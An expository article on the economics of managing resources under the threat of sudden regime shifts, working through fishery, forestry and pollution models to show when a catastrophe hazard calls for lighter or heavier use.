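# Catastrophe hazard and lasting damage: when each calls for more caution, and which describes AI harms

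## The decision and the terms it uses

A regime shift is a sudden, lasting change in how a system behaves. For example, a clear lake turns murky and stays murky, algae take over a coral reef, or a fish population collapses. The climate and financial markets can shift too, and people now worry about comparable events involving artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, environmental economists have studied how heavily someone should use a system they profit from when they know it may shift at some unknown date. In the economists' models, the threat of a shift sometimes calls for lighter use, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes calls for heavier use. The reasons are easiest to see in a fishery.

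### A fishery with one manager

The model comes from *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010), published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2011. One manager controls the whole fishery and wants to maximize the present value of all its future revenue. An irreversible event may hit the fishery at an unknown time.

The stock, written s, is the amount of fish in the water relative to the size the population reaches if nobody fishes. A stock of 0.3 is 30 percent of that size. In other settings, the stock is whatever people run down by using it and preserve by using less. Polasky and colleagues note that the same equations apply to a clean atmosphere, with emissions in place of the catch.

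The growth function, G(s), is the amount of fish that a stock of size s adds in a year. The examples below use G1(s) = s(1 − s), where the 1 in G1 marks the time before the event. A stock of 0.1 adds 0.09 a year, a stock of 0.5 adds 0.25, and a stock of 0.9 adds only 0.09, because a crowded population has little room to grow. If the manager catches an amount h each year, the stock changes at the rate G(s) − h, so it stays constant when the catch equals growth.

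Each unit of fish earns a constant price p, net of the cost of catching it, which we set to 1. This assumes that the price does not fall when the catch is large and that fish cost no more to catch when they are scarce. The second assumption is wrong for many species, but Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give small fish that swim in dense schools as a case where scarcity may barely affect costs. Schooling fish have also collapsed suddenly. Reed and Echavarría Heras, in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, list the North Sea herring, the California sardine and, most spectacularly, the Peruvian anchoveta.

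The manager prefers money now to money later and discounts the future at a rate r, here 0.05 a year. At that rate, a payment of 1 due in ten years is worth about 0.61 today, and a payment of 1 every year forever is worth 1/0.05 = 20.

### The best stock when nothing threatens it

Suppose first that no event can happen. The manager is wondering whether to leave one more small unit of fish in the water for good. Leaving it costs p, the money that the unit would have fetched today. In return the population grows a little faster each year, by G'(s), the slope of the growth function at the current stock, and the manager can catch that extra growth every year without running the stock down. The extra income is p·G'(s) a year for ever, which is worth p·G'(s)/r today. Leaving the unit pays as long as this is more than p. At the best stock the two are equal:

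p·G'(s)/r = p, and therefore G'(s) = r.

Economists call this the golden rule. Under it, a fishery lets the stock grow until the last fish left in the water earns the same return there as its sale price would earn in the bank. The price cancels out, so the rule is the same for a valuable species and a cheap one. The idea that a fish population is capital, and that leaving fish uncaught is a way of investing in it, goes back at least to the 1950s. Munro and Sumaila credit the mathematician Colin Clark with making it the standard way to analyse a fishery.

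For the growth function s(1 − s) the slope is 1 − 2s. Setting 1 − 2s equal to 0.05 gives s = 0.475. A check with small steps, each adding 0.01 to the stock at a cost of 0.010 in lost sales:

| Stock raised from | to | Extra growth each year | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.0019 | 0.038 |
| 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.0006 | 0.012 |
| 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

The benefits of the first two steps outweigh their drawbacks, but those of the third do not, so the manager stops at 0.475. This baseline stock supports a catch of about 0.249 a year.

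The baseline is a financial optimum, which conservationists may not like. Growth peaks at a stock of 0.5, and a manager who did not discount would stay there. With a discount rate of 0.20, the best stock falls to 0.40. Once the rate passes 1, the rule has no solution, because even a very small stock grows more slowly than money invested at that rate, and the most profitable plan is to catch all the fish. Munro and Sumaila recall that results of this kind caused something of a sensation when Clark published them in 1973.

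A second way to find the same stock uses the value function, V(s), the discounted worth of managing the fishery as well as possible from a stock of s onward. At the baseline the manager takes 0.249 a year forever, so V(0.475) = 0.249/0.05, or about 4.99. A manager who starts with 0.6 sells the surplus of 0.125 at once and continues from the baseline, so V(0.6) is about 5.11. One who starts with 0.2 closes the fishery for about 1.3 years until the stock has recovered. The delay lowers the value a little, so V(0.2) is about 4.68.

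The marginal value of the stock is what one more unit of stock adds to the value function. At a stock of 0.2 it is about 1.46, which is more than the price of 1, so the manager does not fish. At 0.475 it has fallen to exactly 1, the same as the price. Comparing marginal value with price determines the catch at every stock. It also makes the policy abrupt, with no fishing below the target and as much as possible above it. If a large catch lowered the price, the manager would spread the adjustment over time.

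### Adding the event

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is constant at 0.02 a year, the chance of the event in the coming year is about 2 percent, the chance of ten years without it is 82 percent, and the average wait is 1/λ = 50 years. Because a constant hazard does not change with time, the average wait after ten years without the event is another 50 years. The hazard can also depend on the stock, s, and is then written λ(s). For a fishery, Reed and Echavarría Heras find it reasonable to assume that a smaller stock is more likely to collapse.

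The fishery's value function is V1(s) before the event and V2(s) after it.

A hazard rate describes the danger of an event with a random trigger. People easily confuse this with the danger of an event that happens when the stock falls below a fixed threshold whose position nobody knows. Tsur and Zemel (2012) distinguish the two in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*. If the only danger is a hidden threshold, a manager runs no risk by keeping the stock at a level it has already been through safely. If the trigger is random, as with a disease outbreak that needs both pollution and the wrong weather, the risk continues year after year even if the manager holds everything steady. The fishery in this model faces a random trigger.

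Work on such problems in environmental economics began with Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976). In her models, a catastrophe cuts society's consumption to zero, either temporarily, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanently, as when society unwittingly uses up a resource that has no substitute. Polasky and colleagues describe her model as having an unknown threshold, which society becomes more likely to cross as pollution or depletion increases. Tsur and Zemel classify the catastrophe in her work on nuclear accidents as randomly triggered. Under either description, the planner has to choose a policy without knowing when a catastrophe will cut it short, which made such problems hard to solve.

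The mathematician William Reed brought a way round the difficulty into resource management in 1987. Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz had used it in 1971 to decide how long to maintain a machine that might break down. Until the event happens, the manager learns nothing except that it has not happened yet. One plan, drawn up at the start, is therefore enough: follow it until the event, then switch to whatever is best afterward. The manager can value that plan by weighting each year's revenue by the chance that the fishery is still intact. With a constant hazard that chance is e^(−λt), and the expected worth of the plan becomes

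∫ e^(−(r+λ)t) · [p·h(t) + λ·V2(s(t))] dt, taken from now to the end of time.

This expression contains no random terms. The first term in the square brackets is revenue while the fishery survives. The second is the chance of the event at each moment multiplied by what the fishery would be worth afterward. The hazard rate is added to the discount rate in the exponent as a premium for the chance that the event happens first. At the baseline stock, with λ = 0.02 and nothing left after the event, a catch of 0.249 a year is worth 0.249/0.07, or 3.56, compared with 4.99 for the safe fishery. If the event instead left a fishery worth 3, the value would be 4.42.

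When the hazard depends on the stock, the hazard accumulated so far replaces λt. Reed and Echavarría Heras track it as a second quantity alongside the fish stock, and the manager's choices affect how it builds up. The ordinary tools for planning under certainty then apply, provided the event is the only random thing in the model. If fish numbers also vary at random from year to year, the modeller usually has to solve the model numerically.

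Reed found that the best stock for a fishery that might collapse could be higher or lower than for a safe fishery, depending on the growth and hazard functions. To find the source of this ambiguity, Polasky and colleagues separated what the event does from whether the manager can influence its probability. This gives four cases, and only one was ambiguous.

### What "more cautious" means

In this literature, "higher or lower" always means compared with what would be best for the same manager, with the same fish, price and discount rate, if the event could not happen. A policy is precautionary if it uses less and keeps a larger stock than this baseline, and aggressive if it uses more and keeps a smaller one. Ren and Polasky (2014) use both terms this way in *The optimal management of renewable resources*. In the running example, the dividing line is 0.475.

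Whether a policy is aggressive or precautionary depends on the stock it aims for, and judging it by the manager's present behaviour can be badly misleading. If a threat makes 0.45 the best stock, the policy is aggressive. But if boats have already fished the stock down to 0.30, the manager still has to close the fishery for about eight months, until the stock recovers to 0.45. If the threat instead makes 0.55 the best stock and the manager takes over a lightly fished population at 0.70, the policy is precautionary even though it begins with a large catch.

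Real fisheries often look more like the first example. When many boats compete for a stock that nobody owns, each has little reason to leave fish for the others. The standard model, which Munro and Sumaila review, predicts a stock well below the level that would serve the fishery best. So an economist who concludes that a threat justifies aggressive use may still be recommending much less fishing than happens today.

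It is also safer to compare stocks than yearly catches, because a more aggressive policy can have a smaller long-run catch and so look more restrained. A manager who runs the stock down from 0.475 to 0.45 takes an extra 0.025 once, and afterwards catches slightly less each year than before (0.2475 instead of 0.2494).

### Two things to find out about any catastrophe

Later work has added many refinements. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, classify models by what triggers the event, how the system behaves afterward and what form the damage takes, and they show that the best response depends on all three. Two questions help a lot in making a first judgement about a particular catastrophe.

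The manager needs to know whether a unit of stock saved before the event is still worth something afterward. A fire that burns down a forest destroys the timber the owner had been letting grow, so the years of waiting earn nothing. A lake that turns murky may still hold all the fish it held the day before, though they will breed more slowly from then on. How bad the event is does not determine whether the saved stock keeps any value.

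In the papers, a hazard is "exogenous" if the decision-maker's actions don't affect it and "endogenous" if they do. For a small country, the hazard of a shift in the global climate is effectively exogenous, because cutting its emissions to zero would barely change the chance of one. The hazard of algae taking over a coral reef is endogenous for the reef's manager, because heavy fishing removes the fish that graze on the reef and makes a takeover more likely.

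## Work out what is left after the event

Suppose the manager cannot change the chance of the event. For example, a disease may arrive from other waters at a hazard rate of 0.10 a year whatever the size of the stock, so the average wait is ten years. The manager controls only how many fish are in the water when the disease arrives, so the best policy depends on what those fish will be worth afterward.

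### The golden rule with an event in it

If no event can happen, the manager stops adding to the stock when G1'(s) = r. To find what the event changes, start with the yearly return on the whole fishery. An owner who sold it for V1(s) and banked the money would receive interest of r·V1(s) a year. Under the best policy the fishery yields the same return:

r·V1(s) = max over h of { p·h + V1'(s)·[G1(s) − h] + λ·[V2(s) − V1(s)] }.

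This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard tool for finding the best policy over time, which Polasky and colleagues use to solve the fishery problem. "Max over h" means the manager picks the catch that maximizes the total in the braces. The first term is revenue, the second is the change in the fishery's value as the stock grows or shrinks, and the third is the expected loss from the event, which is its chance multiplied by the drop from V1 to V2.

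At the stock the manager wants to hold, marginal value again equals price, so V1'(s) = p. Now make the stock one small unit larger and see what happens to each side. The left side rises by r·p. On the right, the larger stock grows by an extra G1'(s), which is worth p·G1'(s). The hazard term changes by λ·[V2'(s) − p], because the extra unit is worth p before the event and V2'(s) after it. Nothing else changes, because the catch equals growth at this stock. Therefore

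r·p = p·G1'(s) + λ·[V2'(s) − p],

and dividing by p and rearranging gives

G1'(s) = r + λ·(1 − V2'(s)/p).

The left side is the extra growth that one more unit brings. On the right, r is the interest the manager gives up by not selling the unit. The ratio V2'(s)/p is the share of the unit's value that survives the event, so 1 minus that ratio is the share the event destroys. Multiplying that share by λ gives the expected loss per year from leaving the unit in the water. The extra growth must cover both the interest and the expected loss. An extra unit adds more growth when the stock is smaller, so a positive correction means a smaller stock and a negative one means a larger stock.

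The rule includes the slope of V2(s), the total worth of the fishery after the event, but not V2(s) itself, which dropped out when we compared one stock with a slightly larger one.

### When the event destroys the stock

If the event kills all the fish for good, the fishery is worth nothing afterward. V2(s) is zero at every stock, so its slope is also zero, and the rule becomes G1'(s) = r + λ. Polasky and colleagues call this Case I. The hazard has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate, for the same reason that a higher risk of dying gives a person less reason to save.

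With r = 0.05 and λ = 0.10, the manager sets 1 − 2s equal to 0.15, and the best stock falls from 0.475 to 0.425. If the manager keeps the stock at 0.475, the fishery is worth 0.2494/0.15, or 1.663. Selling 0.05 at once and continuing from 0.425 is worth 0.05 + 0.2444/0.15, or 1.679. Using the fishery harder therefore raises its value, though only by about 1 percent.

The best stock falls further as collapse becomes more likely. At a hazard rate of 0.50, it is 0.225. At 0.95, when the average wait for a collapse is about a year, r + λ reaches 1 and the manager's best choice is to catch everything immediately.

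Forestry provides the classic example. Reed (1984), in *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation*, studied an owner who plants trees, waits, fells them all and plants again, knowing that a fire may destroy the stand first. Stollery, in *Climate Change and Optimal Rotation in a Flammable Forest*, restates the rule for the best felling age, a. If R(a) is what the timber would sell for at that age, the owner waits until

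R'(a) = (r + λ)·R(a) + r·PV,

where PV is the worth of the land for growing future crops. One more year of growth, on the left, has to pay for the interest on the timber, the chance of losing it, and the rent on land that a new crop could be using. Leave the land aside for a moment and take an interest rate of 5 percent. An owner who faces no fires fells when growth in the timber's value slows to 5 percent a year. If the annual chance of fire is 2 percent, the owner fells when growth slows to 7 percent, which happens when the trees are younger.

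The premium can be large compared with the ordinary discount rate. For Canada's northern forests, Stollery starts from a burn rate of 0.014 a year, because fires and pests disturbed an average stand about once in seventy years. Adding this to the discount rate of 0.02 raises the effective rate by 70 percent.

Recent work on Oregon's Douglas-fir plantations gives a similar result. *Optimal Forest Management of Douglas-fir in Western Oregon* (Kyaw, Susaeta and Crandall, 2025) used an interest rate of 4 percent and fire risks of 0, 0.02 and 0.04. According to *Wildfire risk making timberland less valuable, long harvest rotations less feasible* (Lundeberg, 2025), the best felling age was 65 years without fire risk and 24 years in the worst case. Lesprom's *Wildfire risk cuts Douglas-fir land value by 55%* gives the 24-year figure for a high constant risk. The model includes fluctuating timber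 prices and payments for stored carbon, so its numbers need not match those from the bare formula.

In Reed's model, the owner replants after a fire, so the forest still has value. That value is the same whether the trees that burned were ten years old or sixty. The slope of V2 is therefore zero, although V2 itself is not, and the zero slope is enough to add the full hazard rate to the discount rate.

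### When the stock survives but grows more slowly

Now suppose the event leaves every fish alive but lowers the number the water can support, called the carrying capacity. In Case III of the example by Polasky and colleagues, the carrying capacity falls from 1 to 0.75, so the growth function changes from G1(s) = s(1 − s) to G2(s) = s(1 − s/0.75).

After the event nothing further threatens the fishery, and the ordinary golden rule applies to the new growth function. Setting G2'(s2) = r gives 1 − 2·s2/0.75 = 0.05, so the new best stock, s2, is about 0.356. A manager who holds more than this when the event comes sells the surplus at once, for p·(s − s2), and from then on catches the yearly growth, G2(s2). The worth of the fishery just after the event is therefore

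V2(s) = p·(s − s2) + p·G2(s2)/r.

Only the first term depends on the stock the manager carried into the event. One more unit of stock means one more unit of surplus to sell, at the same price as before, so V2'(s) = p. The correction in the golden rule is λ·(1 − 1), which is zero, so the best stock before the event stays at 0.475. When the event comes, the best stock falls to about 0.356.

The event is still a loss. At a stock of 0.475, a hazard rate of 0.10 lowers the fishery's value from 4.99 to 4.24, and the event lowers it further to 3.86. But the fishery is worth only 4.14 if the manager prepares by fishing down to 0.356 in advance, compared with 4.24 if the manager ignores the threat until the event happens. A manager who fishes down early gains 0.119 in early sales but gives up about 0.020 of growth every year until the event.

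This result holds only if the whole surplus can be sold without lowering the price. If a large catch lowers the price, a sudden surplus is worth less, and Ren (2014) finds that aggressive use is then best under reasonable conditions.

Many events fall between total destruction and a loss of growth alone. Polasky and colleagues expect a partial collapse to give an intermediate result, and the rule shows how much the best stock changes. Suppose the event kills a tenth of the fish and lowers the carrying capacity to 0.75. Each unit preserved then leaves 0.9 of a unit to sell. With λ = 0.10, the required growth rate rises from 0.05 to 0.06, and the best stock falls from 0.475 to 0.470.

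Burnt timber works in much the same way, because owners can often sell some of it. Pato (2020), in *The Optimality of Continuous Cover Versus Rotation Forestry*, studied owners who thin a forest, selling some of the trees and leaving the rest to grow. His rule for thinning has the form of the fishery's rule, with the sale value of the burnt stand in place of V2:

- If burnt timber fetches a fixed price below the normal one, fire risk makes owners thin sooner.
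- If it fetches the full price, fire risk leaves thinning unchanged.
- If the price per cubic metre of burnt timber rises steeply with the size of the stand, an extra cubic metre also raises the price of all the rest. The owner may then do best to thin later than if there were no fires.

The best age for felling the whole stand is harder to choose, because felling also frees the land. Frequent fires will interrupt future crops too, so bare land is worth less and the owner gives up less by leaving the present trees standing. When burnt timber keeps its full price, only this effect remains, and Pato shows that fire risk then lengthens the rotation. Pasalodos-Tato, Pukkala and Rojo Alboreca (2010), in *Optimal management of Pinus pinaster in Galicia (Spain) under risk of fire*, found the same for pine plantations in a region where arson causes most fires and owners can do little about their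 frequency. Patto and Rosa (2021), in *Adapting to frequent fires*, conclude that more frequent fires call for earlier thinning but do not necessarily shorten the rotation. Reed's result holds for an owner who loses the whole stand and cannot thin it first.

### When the stock is worth more afterward

The correction is negative if a unit of stock is worth more after the event than the manager gets by using it today. This happens in de Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, where the stock is cleanliness and emissions deplete it.

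Emissions at a rate E bring a benefit of βE − E²/2 a year, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Emissions add to a quantity of pollution, P, of which a fraction α decays each year. Pollution does damage of γP²/2 a year. The event is a sudden, permanent jump in γ, from γ1 to a larger γ2, after which the same pollution does more damage. De Zeeuw and Zemel offer the model as a rough stand-in for climate change, where the dynamics after a shift are too complicated to model precisely but people may have some idea of the damage.

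To illustrate with our own numbers, let β = 1, α = 0.1, γ1 = 0.015, γ2 = 0.035 and the discount rate be 0.05. If the event cannot happen, the best long-run pollution level is 5. At that level, one more unit of emissions brings a benefit of 0.5, which equals the value of avoiding a unit of pollution, so the planner has no reason to change emissions. If the event happens at that level, the value of avoiding a unit rises to 0.9. The planner therefore wants less pollution when the event comes, even though cutting emissions does not delay it. With a hazard rate of 0.10, the best long-run level before the event is 4.2. After the event it is 3.

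De Zeeuw and Zemel prove that, under a fixed hazard, long-run pollution is always lowest after the event, higher while the event threatens, and highest if the event can never happen. If the economy starts clean, pollution follows the same order at every date. As the hazard rate rises, the planner's target before the event moves toward the target after it, because a very high hazard means that the dirty regime is about to begin anyway.

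They then model a catastrophic event in two ways. In the first, γ2 increases without limit, so any pollution left over from before the event becomes ruinous, and the best long-run level of pollution before the event falls toward zero. In the second, a "doomsday" ends all economic activity, so the economy is worth zero afterward whatever its pollution. Under a fixed hazard of doomsday, the best level of pollution is higher than it would be with no threat. In the numerical example, a doomsday hazard rate of 0.10 raises long-run pollution from 5 to 6.25.

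Doomsday is also the larger loss in that example. An economy with pollution of 5 is worth 3.75 if nothing threatens it, but would be worth 0.35 after the jump in damage and zero after doomsday. The two events are almost equally bad and equally likely, but the right responses to them are opposite.

### Why a worse catastrophe need not call for more caution

Under a fixed hazard, how careful the manager should be before a possible catastrophe depends on the marginal value of what the manager preserved, V2'(s), compared with what the manager could get by using it now, p. If V2'(s) is smaller than p, the threat calls for more use. If the two are equal, it changes nothing. If V2'(s) is larger, it calls for less use. The size of the total loss does not enter the comparison, so a worse catastrophe does not necessarily call for more caution.

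The table applies this test to the fishery. Without any threat, the fishery is worth 4.99 and its best stock is 0.475. Every event has a hazard rate of 0.10, and the second column shows what the fishery is worth just after the event if the stock was 0.475 just before it.

| What the event does | Worth afterward | Marginal value afterward | Best stock beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills all the fish | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |
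| Cuts carrying capacity to 0.10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Cuts carrying capacity to 0.75 and kills a tenth of the fish | 3.81 | 0.9 | 0.470 |
| Cuts carrying capacity to 0.75 | 3.86 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Cuts carrying capacity to 0.75 and raises the price of fish by a fifth | 4.63 | 1.2 | 0.485 |

An event that destroys four-fifths of the fishery's value does not change the policy. The only event in the table that justifies holding more fish is the mildest, which reduces that value by about 7 percent. The price rise in that event might happen because the same disease hits other fisheries and makes surviving fish scarce.

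Total collapse favours heavier use, but very severe events do not always. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, as the damage rises without limit, the planner gives up almost all pollution. Greater severity has this effect because it multiplies the harm from each unit of pollution that the planner left behind. If the event instead imposed a fixed loss, the same for a clean economy and a dirty one, a larger loss would not change the planner's emissions at all.

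A manager who does not know which event is coming can average the marginal values. Suppose a shift has a one-half chance of killing all the fish and otherwise only cuts the carrying capacity to 0.75. The average marginal value is then 0.5, the required growth rate is 0.10, and the best stock is 0.45. A small chance that the stock will be extremely valuable after the event can outweigh a large chance that it will be worthless. For example, if the stock has no value in nine cases out of ten but is worth twenty times its present price in the tenth, the average is 2, and the manager should hold more than 0.475.

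### What setting the aftermath to zero assumes

Many models of catastrophe set V2 to zero. The modeller then does not have to work out how people would manage the system after the event, and if the hazard is fixed, the whole threat reduces to a higher discount rate. De Zeeuw and Zemel advise care in using such models to design policy.

The result depends on the aftermath being worth the same whatever the manager did beforehand, so that past restraint or excess makes no difference to anyone afterward. That worth need not be zero. An aftermath worth minus 1,000 at every stock would lead to the same policy, and so would one worth plus 3. Reed's replanted forest has a positive worth and still gives r + λ.

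This assumption is reasonable for a fishery whose fish have all died. It can still be reasonable if the fishery eventually recovers, provided that the recovery does not depend on how many fish there were before the collapse. The assumption is much stranger for pollution. A doomsday worth zero ends both the benefits of economic activity and the damage from pollution, so a more polluted economy has less to lose. In the numerical example, an economy that held pollution steady at any level above 8 would do more harm than good every year, and doomsday would count as an improvement. If people survive the event and have to live with the pollution, the assumption is wrong, and it can reverse the policy.

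An analyst has to ask who is left after the event and what they inherit before setting the value of what follows to zero. Survivors who depend on the stock may value another unit of it more than people do today, even though they are much worse off overall. A model that sets the value of their whole situation to zero leaves this out. The zero also fixes the size of the loss, which matters only when the manager can change the chance of the event.

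## Ask whether conduct changes the chance of the event

The disease in the last examples came from other waters, and nothing the manager did affected its likelihood. But managers can affect the chance of many other collapses. Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact*, cite a count of 366 fisheries that collapsed between 1950 and 2000, mostly because of overfishing. If a thin stock is more likely to collapse than a full one, each fish left in the water helps to protect the others, and the golden rule needs another term to account for that protection.

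### The golden rule with a responsive hazard

We assume the hazard rate falls as the stock grows. Most of the examples below use λ(s) = 0.4(1 − s)². The hazard rate is then zero at an unfished stock of 1, about 0.11 a year at the baseline stock of 0.475, and about 0.26 a year at a stock of 0.2. The slope λ'(s) is the change in the hazard rate per unit of stock. It is negative here because more fish mean less danger.

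In the equation for the yearly return on the fishery, the term for the event becomes λ(s)·[V2(s) − V1(s)]. Making the stock one small unit larger has the same effects as before, and it now also changes the hazard rate by λ'(s). This change applies to the whole drop from V1 to V2. Collecting the terms and dividing by p gives

G1'(s) = r + λ(s)·(1 − V2'(s)/p) + λ'(s)·(V1(s) − V2(s))/p.

The last term is the benefit of making the event less likely. It is negative whenever the event is a loss, so the manager requires less growth from the last unit and the best stock is larger.

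This is the only place in the rule where the total loss, V1 − V2, appears. A householder who worries about fire and is considering another chair need only ask whether the chair would survive one. The value of the whole house matters when the householder is considering a smoke alarm. A fish left in the water is like the chair if the hazard is fixed, because the only question about the event is whether the fish would survive it. If the hazard responds to the stock, leaving the fish also changes the chance of the event, so the total loss matters too, as it does for the smoke alarm.

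To use the rule, the manager also has to know V1. At a stock that the manager means to hold,

V1(s) = [p·G1(s) + λ(s)·V2(s)] / (r + λ(s)),

which is the yearly catch plus the expected worth of what follows the event, discounted at the interest rate plus the hazard rate.

### Productivity loss with a responsive hazard

Suppose the event cuts the carrying capacity from 1 to 0.75 and kills no fish. A unit of stock then keeps its full sale value, so V2'(s) = p and the middle term of the rule is zero. What remains is

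G1'(s) = r + λ'(s)·(V1(s) − V2(s))/p.

Polasky and colleagues call this Case IV and show that the best policy is always precautionary. Because λ'(s) is negative, they only need to prove that V1 is larger than V2.

The proof considers a manager who acts from the start as if the event had already happened, and catches exactly what would be best under the poorer growth function. The fish are still growing at the better rate, so the manager can always carry out this plan and will have surplus fish to sell. This plan is therefore worth more than V2. The best plan is worth at least as much as this one, so V1 is larger than V2. The last term of the rule is then negative, so G1'(s) is below r and the best stock is above the baseline.

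With λ(s) = 0.4(1 − s)², the best stock rises from 0.475 to about 0.55. Under this threat, a fishery would be worth 4.21 if held at 0.475 and 4.32 if held at 0.546. By moving to the higher stock, the manager forgoes 0.071 in sales and gains 0.106 in value. The yearly catch hardly changes, and almost all of the gain comes from delaying the event, from an average of about nine years to about twelve.

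The severity of the event affects the policy when the hazard responds to the manager's conduct. The best stock is then about 0.55 if the event cuts the carrying capacity to 0.75, and about 0.69 if the event cuts it to 0.10. Under a fixed hazard, the manager held the stock at 0.475 in both cases.

Polasky and colleagues offer Case IV as support for the precautionary principle, which in their view had lacked a rigorous justification except under rather limited conditions. Their own result requires a hazard that falls as the stock grows, and it assumes that the price of fish does not depend on the size of the catch. They also cannot rule out that the rule has several solutions. If the hazard drops sharply over a narrow range of stocks, the best long-run stock may depend on the starting stock, because a badly depleted fishery may be too far below the safe range to be worth rebuilding.

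### Stock collapse with a responsive hazard

If the event kills all the fish, V2 and its slope are both zero and the rule becomes

G1'(s) = r + λ(s) + λ'(s)·V1(s)/p.

This is Case II, which most earlier work had studied. The extra fish may die in the collapse, which is a reason to sell them now, but they also make the collapse less likely, which is a reason to keep them. Either reason can be stronger.

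With the same hazard function, 0.4(1 − s)², the chance of losing the extra unit adds 0.110 to the required growth at the baseline stock of 0.475, and the benefit of avoiding a collapse subtracts 0.654. The second effect is much larger, so the best stock rises to about 0.73. This lowers the hazard rate from 0.11 to about 0.03 a year and lengthens the average wait for a collapse from nine years to 34. The manager gives up about a fifth of the yearly catch to keep the stock at this level. The fishery is then worth 2.49, compared with 1.56 at the baseline, and leaving the extra fish in the water forgoes only about 0.25 in sales.

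Now let the hazard be λ(s) = 0.10 + 0.01(1 − s)², which changes very little with the stock. At the baseline it is 0.103, close to the rate in the first example, but the manager can do very little to reduce it. The chance of losing the extra unit adds 0.103 to the required growth, while the benefit of making collapse less likely subtracts only 0.017. The best stock falls to about 0.43, below the baseline. The two fisheries therefore call for opposite policies, even though they face the same kind of collapse at almost the same baseline rate.

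The rule roughly implies that extra stock is worth keeping if the proportional reduction in the hazard, multiplied by the value of the fishery, exceeds the price of the extra fish. Under the steep function, adding 0.01 to the baseline stock cuts the hazard by 3.8 percent. The fishery is worth 1.56, so the reduction is worth 0.059, about six times the 0.01 that the fish would sell for. Under the nearly flat function, the same addition cuts the hazard by 0.1 percent, which is worth less than 0.002.

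De Zeeuw and Zemel reach the same test for the "doomsday" in their pollution model. In the numerical example, a fixed hazard of 0.10 raises the best level of pollution from 5 to 6.25. If the hazard is 0.10 at a pollution level of 5 but rises by more than 0.04 with each extra unit, the planner should instead keep pollution below 5.

This test depends on how much could be lost, so a large enough loss can justify caution even when the hazard is nearly flat. Suppose the collapse also ruins the coast around the fishery, whatever the stock was beforehand. This extra damage would not change the policy under a fixed hazard, but under the nearly flat hazard, damage above about 25 starts to favour keeping the stock above the baseline. That is five times the value of a fishery that faces no threat.

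When conduct has more influence on the chance of an event, the best level of caution can rise or fall. *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management* (Nkuiya and Diekert, 2023) gives a fishery example in which the chance of permanent closure each period is 0.8·e^(−γy). Here y is the stock left after fishing, and γ sets how strongly the chance responds to it. When γ is zero, the manager cannot affect the chance, and the best stock to leave is about 11 percent below what it would be without the threat. As γ increases, the best stock rises, passing the no-threat level at a γ of about 0.15 and peaking at 1.3 times that level when γ is 0.91. It then falls back toward the no-threat level, because a modest stock is enough to make closure very unlikely and leaving more fish barely reduces the chance further.

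Caution is also of little use when it cannot make a system safe. Polasky and colleagues describe a model by Brozović and Schlenker in which random shocks can push a system over a threshold. As the shocks get larger, they justify more precaution at first, but very large shocks justify less because the manager can no longer do much to prevent a crossing.

### The four cases together

Polasky and colleagues present their results in a two-by-two table. The version below adds the best stocks from the fishery example, where the baseline is 0.475 and the fixed hazard is 0.10.

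| What the event does | Fixed hazard | Responsive hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stock collapse | Case I: heavier use (0.425) | Case II: ambiguous (0.73 if steep, 0.43 if nearly flat) |
| Productivity loss | Case III: no change (0.475) | Case IV: lighter use (0.55 if steep) |

In this table, a productivity loss either leaves the policy unchanged or makes it more cautious, and the event that can justify faster use is stock collapse. The paper is commonly summarized as showing that a threat that "raises the hazard" calls for caution and one that "lowers productivity" calls for faster use. The second half of that summary is wrong for this model. Later work, including that of Ren and Polasky, does find that a coming loss of productivity can justify faster use, but it assumes that extra catch brings shrinking benefits.

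The contrast is also badly drawn, because use can raise the hazard of an event that also lowers productivity. The first concerns the event's cause and the second its effect. For example, heavy fishing on a coral reef makes a takeover by algae more likely, and the takeover then makes the fish grow more slowly. This is Case IV, and the summary would put it on both sides of the contrast.

"Raising the hazard" can mean that the level of the hazard, λ, is high, or that the hazard responds strongly to what the manager does, so its slope, λ', is steep. Only a steep slope is a reason for caution. If a collapse becomes more likely for reasons unrelated to the manager's actions, the best stock to keep is smaller.

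Specialists make similar mistakes. In a footnote to the 2012 revision of *Strategic Exploitation of a Common Resource under Environmental Risk* (2009), Fesselmeyer and Santugini say that Polasky and colleagues found conservative behaviour whether the risk is exogenous or endogenous. Polasky and colleagues actually found that an exogenous risk either leaves use unchanged or increases it.

### When people should be more careful before the event than after it

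Under a fixed hazard, de Zeeuw and Zemel's planner allows more pollution before the jump in damage than after it, which seems natural because pollution does less harm before the jump. De Zeeuw and Zemel show that if the hazard rises steeply with pollution, the planner may instead allow less pollution before the jump than after it.

Write P̂ for the best long-run pollution level after the event and h(P) for the hazard rate at pollution P. Suppose the planner is holding pollution at P̂ before the event and wonders whether to allow a little more. Damage is still low, so the planner gains (γ2 − γ1)·P̂ from the extra unit, compared with the dirty regime, where P̂ is exactly right. The extra unit also raises the hazard by h'(P̂), and the event would cost (γ2 − γ1)·P̂²/2 divided by ρ + h(P̂), where ρ is their symbol for the discount rate. The jump in damage, γ2 − γ1, appears in both the gain and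 the cost and cancels out. The planner should keep pollution below P̂ if

h'(P̂) > 2·[ρ + h(P̂)] / P̂.

In the running example, P̂ is 3 and the discount rate is 0.05. If the hazard rate at that level is 0.10, the right side equals 0.10, so the hazard rate must rise by more than 0.10 per unit of pollution. A hazard that rises with the fourth power of pollution meets this condition. The best long-run pollution level before the event is then about 2.8, compared with 4.2 when the hazard is fixed at 0.10. After the event, the planner lets pollution rise to 3 because the event can no longer be prevented, even though each unit now does more than twice as much harm.

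### Whose conduct counts

The analysis so far has assumed that one manager controls the whole stock. Most hazards that people can affect depend on what many people do at once, so which column of the table applies depends on who is deciding. For one small country, the chance of a climate shift is fixed, although all countries together can change it.

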